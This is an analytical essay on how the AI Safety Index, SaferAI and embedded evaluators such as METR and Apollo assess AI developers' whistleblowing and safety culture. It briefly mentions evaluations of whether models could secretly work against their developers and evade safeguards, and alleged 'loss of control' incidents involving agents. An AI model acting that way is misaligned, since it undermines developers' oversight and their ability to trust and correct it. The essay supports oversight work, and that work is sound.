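Outside raters turn published policies, press reports and what companies tell them into scores that customers and journalists can compare. They rarely see what happens after an employee raises a concern. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, released in July, has an indicator for whether staff can report safety concerns without fear, which reflects culture more directly than most of what raters measure.

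### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The institute begins by choosing indicators, the practices and outcomes on which it wants to compare companies. The Summer 2026 edition has 37, and 35 of them come from the previous edition so that readers can follow a company over time. They fall into six domains:

- risk assessment (six indicators)
- current harms (nine)
- safety frameworks (four)
- existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (four)
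- governance and accountability (four)
- information sharing (ten)

The institute then picks companies, mainly by how capable their models are, and includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gather official documents, research papers, test results and news reports on each company. They also send out a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered in 2026. The institute can't verify what companies claim, so it assumes their official reports are truthful.

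Seven experts grade the companies, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford. They receive the evidence sorted by domain, and each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains they know well. There is no formula for weighting the indicators within a domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4, a B is 3, down to 0 for an F, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus). It averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score, then averages the six domain scores.

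Averaging grades hides disagreement among reviewers. If three reviewers give a company's governance a B, a C and a D, the score is 2.0, the same as if all three had given it a C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
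| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the institute's scorecard but a C+ in the text of the full report. The C is probably right, because all nine overall grades in the scorecard fit a rule in which a company earns a grade only if its score reaches the minimum for that grade. The minimum for a C+ is 2.3, and OpenAI scored 2.28.

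The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and gave it to the reviewers the same day. The grades therefore don't reflect the Hugging Face breach in July, Anthropic's three breaches, or later evidence in OpenAI's favor, such as its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The evidence was more than two months old when eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported the grades on August 9. The institute states the cut-off date on its website, but a reader who sees only the letter grade won't know it.

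### What the reporting-culture indicator asks for

One of the four governance indicators covers a company's legal structure and whether it puts safety ahead of profit. The other three are about whistleblowing. Two of them assess how much of its reporting policy a company publishes and how good the policy is. The last, "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", measures behavior, specifically whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and with confidence that somebody will address them.

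Reviewers consider six kinds of evidence: past whistleblowing cases, the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, what leaders say about dissent, outside evidence of how safe staff feel speaking up, leaks, and safety-related departures. By the institute's description, a company with good practice has recently protected staff who reported concerns and acted on what they said. It has promised not to enforce old agreements against people who talk about safety, its leaders praise internal critics, and it has had no credible case of retaliation for 24 months. In at least one anonymized survey, 70% or more of its staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear".

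Evidence from the last 24 months is supposed to count twice as much as older evidence, to reward companies that reform. OpenAI's non-disparagement terms for departing staff became public in May 2024, just over 24 months before the institute stopped collecting evidence, so they should get only half the weight of newer evidence.

The 70% standard is attractive because it relies on what staff say rather than what the company promises in its policy, but nobody can apply it yet. The institute's evidence on the nine companies contains no staff survey result of this kind, and none of its 16 whistleblowing questions for companies covers one, so a developer that already surveys its staff has no obvious place to report the result. Adding a question would be an easy improvement, although a company with a poor result could decline to answer it.

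A company could also pass with a serious problem. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 employees work on safety. If 90% of the other employees agree with the statement but only 40% of the safety staff do, 875 people agree and the company reports 87.5%, even though most of its safety staff, the people most likely to notice a dangerous model, do not feel safe. Low response rates cause a similar problem. If 600 of the 1,000 reply and 450 of those agree, the company can report 75%, although only 45% of its staff have said they feel safe. A useful survey result would therefore include the response rate and a separate figure for safety teams.

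A more serious problem is that the wording doesn't cover whether managers act on concerns. In Westrum's bureaucratic organization, managers may ignore a concern without punishing the person who raised it. Staff at a calculative developer might all agree that they can raise concerns without fear, because the form is easy to fill in and nobody has suffered for using it. A second statement, such as "when I raised a concern, I learned what the company did about it", would better show whether the company is proactive. It should go only to people who have raised a concern, since everyone else would have to guess.

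The institute doesn't explain why it chose 70%. A company with 3,000 employees could meet that threshold even if 900 of them didn't feel safe. That may be acceptable at an ordinary business, but it's a lot at an AI developer whose staff are supposed to catch problems that tests miss.

### Whether few leaks should count in a company's favor

The description of good practice ends with a company that has "Little public leaks as issues are addressed internally". Outsiders can roughly observe how much leaks, but they can't observe whether issues are addressed internally, which is the reason for counting few leaks as good. As with a lack of public criticism, the cause could be good management or fear.

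Suppose, for illustration, that a proactive developer has a 70% chance of going a year without a leak. A calculative developer has the same chance if it frightens its staff, but a 40% chance if its staff are not afraid, because some of them take unresolved complaints to reporters. If half of calculative developers frighten their staff, 55% of calculative developers have no leaks, and a year without leaks raises an assessor's estimate that a developer is proactive from 20% to 24%. If all of them do, the estimate stays at 20%.

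The panel appeared to give companies little credit for having no reported problems. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblower cases, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, yet all three got an F for governance. Their lack of published reporting policies would explain much of that. The institute said the reviewers disagreed about how to treat these companies, with some finding "not much to evaluate" and others noting that nobody had reported any retaliation.

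The criterion still gives developers a bad incentive, because tracking down the people who talk to outsiders is a faster way to reduce leaks than answering staff concerns. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 after a leak will probably make its staff more careful about what they share, whoever was responsible. A future panel that followed the guidance literally could lower OpenAI's score for possible retaliation but also raise it because there were fewer leaks afterwards. It would be better for assessors to ignore the number of leaks and judge what they reveal. A leaked product design reveals almost nothing about culture, unlike a memo in which managers dismiss a warning.

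Press coverage affects the other evidence too. Larger companies tend to have more disputes, and English-speaking reporters follow some companies much more closely than others. Some cases also don't concern AI. One of the Google cases in the institute's evidence began with a complaint about a sales manager's behavior, and the judge later dismissed all of the employee's claims. Such cases are relevant because a company that punishes people for reporting harassment may well punish them for reporting a dangerous test, but a claim that a court has rejected should count for very little.

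### Good policies and poor records

The institute judges the quality of reporting policies with a 29-item checklist, scoring each item from 0 to 10. It took most of the items from international standards on whistleblowing, including an EU directive, and added some about AI.

| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
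| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Governance and quality assurance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The first and last groups cover provisions that are easy to draft, such as who may report and which subjects count. The row with near-zero scores covers whether a company checks that its system works. One item in that row is regular measurement of outcomes, the time investigations take, the share of anonymous reports, cases of retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported. All nine companies scored zero on it. Meta's score of 2 in the row comes entirely from training its staff.

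These companies may keep figures privately and still score zero, because the institute gives no points where it has no information. The institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are open about their reporting systems, and that large companies publish yearly statistics on such systems. AI developers could do the same. In Hudson's terms, the checklist mostly shows that a reporting process is in place. Without figures on use and outcomes, an outsider can't tell whether the process is in operation, let alone effective.

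Small differences between the averages mean little. Google scores higher than OpenAI, although OpenAI publishes a full whistleblowing policy and Google doesn't, and Google's score depends largely on what it told the institute in a survey. Google's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because it has 10 on all four AI safety items but 9 for the group. Averaging the five groups reproduces the overall scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but Google's individual items give 5.8 instead of 5.6, which would put it first.

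Anthropic's zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives is also puzzling, because the institute notes elsewhere in the same report that complaints about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer go to a board member. A strict marker might object that this covers only one executive, but zero still seems harsh.

The panel looked beyond the policy scores and found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. The inconsistency was sharpest at Meta, which has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. Google's policy scored within 0.1 of Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind got a C- for governance and Anthropic a B. Differences in legal structure and openness must explain part of that gap, but because the weights are confidential, it is impossible to say how much is due to the track records.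 According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers of the previous edition, published in December 2025, had also complained that companies' safety practices did not match their published governance frameworks.

Even a perfect governance grade wouldn't show that a company is proactive, because a very good calculative company would also meet the criteria. The institute tells reviewers that an A means "Clear, enforceable accountability across all levels", with strong systems for whistleblowing, legal matters and oversight.

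### How much reporting culture affects the overall score

Reporting culture is one of four indicators in one of six domains. If all the indicators in a domain counted equally, its share of the overall score would be

$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{24} \approx 4.2\%$$

A company that went from an F to an A on this indicator, which covers how it treats staff who speak up, would gain 4 points on the indicator and 4/24, or about 0.17, overall. That would not move any of the top four past the company above it. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. The indicator could still change a company's overall letter grade. OpenAI needed only 0.02 more for a C+, which is about half a letter grade on this indicator.

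Equal weighting is an assumption, because the reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. If every reviewer graded governance on reporting culture alone, the indicator would make up a sixth of the total, and the same change would shift the total by 0.67. If they all ignored reporting culture, the change would have no effect. The actual effect is presumably between the two, but nobody outside the panel can calculate it.

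An indicator's weight depends on how many indicators are in its domain. Information sharing has ten, so each would be worth a sixtieth of the total under equal weights. Reporting culture would then count two and a half times as much as whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions for its models. That order of importance seems sensible, but it results from how the institute grouped its indicators.

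Culture is also one of six parts of the risk governance indicator in the safety frameworks domain. If all weights were equal, this part would add 1/144 to culture's share of the total, bringing it to just under 5%. The evidence for it is mostly reporting rules and the names of safety teams, so it adds little information about behavior.

### Scoring what a framework promises

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in risk management, uses a narrower method than the institute. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies and deliberately ignored everything else the companies had published. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, treats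 them and governs the whole process.

Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%. A company that doesn't mention a practice gets 0%, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%, and one that addresses it well and in detail gets 75%. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. They published the passage behind each score, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

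Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. On governance, the category that includes safety culture, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that copied the best governance commitment from each of the others would have scored 75%, so the low scores can't be due only to the field being young. More than half of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

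The criteria for culture include risk culture and speak-up culture, each worth a third of the marks for that part of governance. xAI did well on both, with 50% for risk culture and 75% for speak-up culture. But the Future of Life Institute gave xAI's whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10, and its panel gave the company an F for governance. xAI's framework says that employees have whistleblower protections and can report imminent threats to public safety to the authorities, and that the company intends to publish a survey of its employees about important future developments in AI. Both results fit the raters' own rules, since a rater who scores the text gives credit for such statements, while the institute also looked for the policy behind them and found that xAI hadn't published one.

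A score for a document measures what a company promises, so it will be too low for a careful company that writes little down and too high for one that promises more than it does. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of the second problem, because it released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. They add that the criteria don't test whether a promised process is any good. A company could earn full marks for hiring outside auditors and then choose incompetent ones.

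No company in the study scored above 10% for committing to a process that would find new kinds of risk. This is the study's most relevant finding for a proactive culture, because looking for problems nobody has listed yet defines the proactive stage. But the scores measure commitments rather than practice, so they don't show that companies never look for new hazards. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attacking a model without a fixed list of faults to look for) in 2022. The researchers gave it no credit because the practice wasn't in Anthropic's framework and they couldn't tell whether it had continued. They would not have counted OpenAI's search of real-world use for kinds of misalignment nobody had thought to test for, either.

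SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents, including research papers. It knowingly gave up that wider evidence when it switched to rating only frameworks, because large companies publish far more than small ones and because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported in July 2025 on a version that already used 65 criteria and examined only frameworks.

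The results are also dated. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which still included the pledge to pause that the company later dropped. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so an assessor should use the updated ratings for current frameworks.

### Other ratings, and why their agreement proves little

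AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, considers safety research and descriptions of particular models as well as frameworks. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%. They attribute the difference to Meta's framework, which is more explicit about how harm could occur and makes firmer commitments to monitor released models. SaferAI's ranking is better for judging what the two companies have committed to do, while AI Lab Watch is more useful for judging what they have done, though it doesn't rate culture either.

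Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023 and May 2024, measures how much companies disclose about their models. Disclosure helps outsiders check a company's other practices, but a company can be open about its products and still ignore its staff.

Anthropic comes first in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study, but the two ratings share sources. The index bases its frameworks domain on SaferAI's list of indicators and used evidence that SaferAI supplied. It also builds on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, and AIWI, the whistleblowing nonprofit, supported its work on reporting policies. The index's panel assigns its own grades, but a well-written framework would help a company in both ratings. Their agreement is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than one rating alone, but much weaker than agreement between two independent ratings.

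### What the raters say in their defense

The institute concedes the main criticism, that its focus on practices it can observe and document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also says that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. It responds that it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. A rating that mostly leaves culture out is still better than one that judges culture by rumor.

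Raters have good reason to give a company no points when it discloses nothing. The company has the information and the public doesn't, so giving it the benefit of the doubt would reward secrecy. Publishing the number of staff reports and what came of them would take a developer little effort. The institute's questions may also have helped persuade Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, though whistleblowing groups were asking for the same thing.

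Scoring promises is also useful. Stelling and colleagues argue that once one company makes a commitment, its competitors can't easily call it impractical. Written commitments also let outsiders notice when a company weakens them. The institute's panel pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, which it could do only because the pledges were in writing. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, so a promise in a framework is more credible than the same promise in a blog post.

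These arguments justify publishing ratings, but they don't make a rating a measure of culture. eWeek suggests that the Index is more useful for comparing how companies govern themselves than for ranking their products, and notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs. Some of the Index's indicators have little to do with safety practice. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A developer could be very good at finding its own mistakes and still disagree with that call.

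The institute publishes the evidence behind its grades in full, and this evidence is more useful to an assessor than the grades. As with required acts, an assessor usually learns more from bad findings than from good ones. A good written policy barely changes the estimated probability that a developer is proactive, because almost any company can write one. Suppose, however, that a developer is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee, which a proactive developer would do with probability 0.05 and a calculative one with probability 0.2 (both figures are invented). That finding lowers the estimate from 20% to 6%.

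## What an assessor with inside access could check

An assessor inside the company could follow a complaint through to its outcome and ask an engineer what happened after she raised a warning, which a rater working from public documents can't do. The nuclear industry has methods for this kind of work, and in autumn 2026 AI developers began to let small teams of outsiders into their offices.

### How nuclear plants assess their culture

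IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) is the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance for plants that want to examine their own culture. It describes five methods, and each picks up something the others tend to miss:

- Document review covers what the company has written down, including what it never wrote down.
- Questionnaires reach everyone and allow comparison between departments.
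- Interviews give people room to explain why they act as they do.
- Focus groups bring out what colleagues are willing to say in front of one another.
- Observation catches what people do on an ordinary shift, whatever they say about it.

The methods can produce contradictory results. The IAEA has the team identify themes and draw conclusions separately for each method before combining them in an overall analysis. Suppose 85% of a plant's staff write in a questionnaire that they report every fault, but an observer on the night shift sees two operators silence an alarm without logging it. An averaged score would hide the problem, but a team that keeps the results apart has to ask why they differ. It may learn that the operators answered honestly but don't count a familiar alarm as a fault.

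The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, directs its inspectors to the corrective action program, where a plant records problems and tracks their repair. How well the plant uses it to find, rank and resolve problems is evidence about its culture. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its specialist inspectors similar methods, which Shaw describes as suited to targeted assessments and to diagnosing problems that may be affecting safety.

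The IAEA warns against treating a safety culture assessment as a search for faults, because people become defensive and the team sees only the surface of the culture. It also advises first-time organizers to get outside help, since the work requires psychology and sociology more than engineering. Both points are awkward for AI developers, because an assessor who will publish a verdict can't easily persuade staff that the visit is only for learning, and the developers' outside assessors are mostly technical researchers.

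### Whether the results predict accidents

The IAEA uses past failures to argue that safety culture matters. It lists weaknesses in safety culture among the causes of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and of less serious events at plants such as Davis-Besse in Ohio and Forsmark in Sweden. In a later paper, Shaw also relies on accident investigations.

Such investigations start from plants where something went wrong, which limits what they can prove. If investigators find a weak culture at four out of five plants that had accidents, but 80% of all plants have an equally weak culture, the finding shows no link between culture and accidents. Investigators also know that an accident happened, which makes it easy to find fault with the plant's culture.

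A better test would assess many plants first and count their failures afterwards. But a plant that gets a bad assessment may fix the problem and then have no accident, which would make a useful assessment look like a poor predictor. An assessor at an AI developer should therefore treat the results as a description of the company rather than a forecast.

### A procedure for an AI developer

An assessor could adapt the nuclear methods to an AI developer in four steps. The last column describes behavior that would be hard to explain if the company were only following its procedures.

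| Step | Likely finding at the calculative stage | Likely finding at the proactive stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trace past launch decisions | Safety staff advised on thresholds, and nobody answered their other doubts | Safety staff raised doubts outside the framework, and managers changed the launch or wrote down why they didn't |
| Follow reported concerns to their outcome | Someone confirmed that staff had followed procedure and closed the case | Someone looked for the same fault elsewhere and told the reporter what changed |
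| Compare the near-miss log with public disclosures | The company published what a rule or an outsider forced it to | The company published embarrassing cases and recorded its reasons for withholding others |
| Survey staff by team | Managers watch the company average | Managers visit the teams with the worst answers and change something |

To check launch decisions, the assessor needs emails and drafts from before the launch, because the final memo may leave out objections that someone withdrew under pressure. The assessor may be able to review every launch of the biggest models, since a small team could read the records of all 12 frontier launches that David Robinson worked on at OpenAI. For minor releases, the assessor, rather than the developer, should choose the sample and include launches that went smoothly.

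OpenAI also has two cases that an assessor could start with. Not For Private Gain (2026), which scrutinizes how OpenAI's nonprofit oversees the company, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. The details aren't public, but an assessor could find out whether the framework required those delays or the committee had seen a danger that the framework missed. The lack of pushback is encouraging, though it could also mean that the committee asks only for delays it expects to get. Comparing early drafts of its advice with the final version would help show whether it holds back.

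Reported concerns are more numerous, so it makes sense to sample them. Suppose a company has 200 on file and mishandled 20 of them. A random sample of 20 would include at least one mishandled case about 89% of the time, but a sample chosen by the company could include none.

Many concerns never reach the formal channel. The OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' messages in May 2026, for example, may never have filed a report. An assessor can find such cases by asking each interviewee what last worried them about a model and searching the company's records for that concern.

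The near-miss log is most useful when the assessor checks it against both the company's public disclosures and incidents the assessor finds independently, for example by reading a random sample of agents' transcripts. The independent search is needed since a log can match the disclosures perfectly and still leave out most of what happened. For OpenAI, California's lawsuit provides a third source. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and alleged that OpenAI's culture puts growth before safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI may have a good answer to many of them, but an assessor with the log could check how many of the 80 incidents the company had recorded, and when.

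### The survey and the people who don't answer it

Suppose an invented developer has 1,000 staff and asks whether they feel safe raising concerns. 400 reply, and 80% of them say yes. If only half of the other 600 feel safe, the true figure is

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.62$$

The 320 people who said yes and the 300 who would have add up to 62%. The company could truthfully announce 80% and pass the Future of Life Institute's 70% standard, although it would have failed if everyone had answered.

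The assumption that half of the silent staff feel safe is a guess, since people may skip a survey because they are frightened or because they are busy. If none of the 600 silent staff feel safe, the figure for the whole company is 32%, and if all of them do, it is 92%. An assessor with inside access can narrow this range by interviewing 60 of them, chosen at random, in private. If 30 of the 60 feel safe, the share among all 600 is probably within 13 percentage points of 50%, which puts the figure for the whole company between about 54% and 70%. This assumes that all 60 agree to talk and answer honestly.

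Results by team are more useful than the average but harder to keep anonymous. In a team of four, one unhappy answer may identify the person who gave it. The assessor should therefore hold the raw answers and give management results only for groups of, say, ten or more.

### What "Frontier AI Auditing" proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how outsiders could verify developers' safety claims using non-public information. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three groups that OpenAI later chose as assessors.

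They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, because a model that passes its tests can still do harm inside a badly run organization. They include safety culture among the slower-changing things that auditors should assess deeply but periodically. Automated tools would continuously monitor software that changes daily, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Conclusions would expire once their assumptions no longer held. Expiry seems right for conclusions about culture too, since a few dismissals can quickly change what staff are willing to say, even within a week.

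Auditors' access would include governance records, training processes, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff, in proportion to how much confidence the audit is meant to give. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1, the best of current practice, is their recommended baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more access, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organization.
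- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Until level 4 is possible, a determined company could mislead an assessor about something important in its safety culture. Checking interviews against records makes this harder, but the company controls its records too.

### What developers have promised and what they have allowed

In his September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators would follow decisions about building and deploying models, speak directly to staff, verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and look for blind spots. These tasks are close to a mandate for assessing culture. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI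 would match it.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and a company could probably satisfy that wording with a much narrower review than Amodei described.

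By late November, the two most detailed arrangements looked like this:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, announced October 15 | Six people for four months, announced November 16 |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must be told before substantive talks with anyone else |
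| Limits on information | No customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, model architecture | No internal Slack; OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redactions for confidentiality, but not because a finding is unfavorable |

The Anthropic terms, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, would allow METR to do much of the four-step procedure if it chose to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its risk assessments. By November 5, METR had published reviews of the misalignment and automated research chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing with safety culture as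 its stated subject. Anthropic's other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the same report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's program has three other participants. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce is checking the quality of its alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the internal workings of its models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of groups but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce may come closest in a follow-up planned for early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results inform release decisions.

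Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, the group that found the wiki posts, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She added that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. A pilot with tight limits is a reasonable start, but Altman had promised access like an employee's, and an employee would struggle to do the job without being able to read Slack.

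Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in an earlier pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot concerned the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, so it too provided little information about how managers treat warnings.

Illinois will require independent compliance audits from 2028, and large developers will have to publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Like any required act, passing an audit will be weak evidence of a proactive culture. But the law could help indirectly by making it normal for outsiders to read internal files.

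### Who pays, and who can keep a secret

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that AI developers, unlike banks, can choose their assessors and end their visits, which gives an assessor who hopes to return a reason to be lenient. METR and Redwood's reviewers acknowledged that concern about being invited back had affected some of their drafting after the Hugging Face breach.

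Financial ties add to the problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice to judge Anthropic's culture. Nonprofits that bring their own funding are in a better position, such as METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

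Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Both companies still choose their own assessors.

Developers have reasonable grounds for confidentiality. An outsider who works with several of them could leak one developer's secrets to another, even by accident. METR also disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to keep the embedded team's work hidden from METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic.

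A culture assessment depends on the confidentiality of staff, which gets less attention. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a sensible check against rumor for a claim about a training run. It works badly for a statement such as "I was afraid to object", because the employee's word is most of the evidence and the company isn't the right party to confirm it. Asking for confirmation could also reveal who had talked. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful protection but may not reassure a frightened employee.

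### Staff coached for the visit

Any company will prepare its employees for an assessor, and some of this is legitimate, such as explaining which customer data they mustn't share. Coaching becomes a problem when staff learn what to say about their managers. Employees can rehearse answers to general questions, so an assessor should ask about particular events: what the employee last objected to, whom they told and what happened the next day. The assessor can then compare the answers with messages from the time. If people in different teams describe the company's openness in the same phrases, someone has probably coached them.

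A developer can hide problems from an assessor more effectively by choosing the interviewees than by coaching them. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in a department think managers ignore warnings. Ten people drawn at random would include at least one of the 30 about 98% of the time, but a list drawn up by the managers might include none. OpenAI's pre-approval of interviewees is therefore a bigger obstacle to judging its culture than any briefing it might give them. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if the assessor also chose whom to invite.

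Some employees will keep quiet even if no one has coached them to. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, as writing that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an assessor who hears no complaints at OpenAI should find out whether staff believe they are allowed to complain to an assessor.

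Staff find it harder to rehearse for a long stay than for an interview. They can't keep up an act through four months of ordinary meetings, particularly when a launch is late and someone has just found a fault. The reviewers of the Hugging Face breach had six days on site, which was enough to study transcripts but not to watch how managers behave under that kind of pressure.
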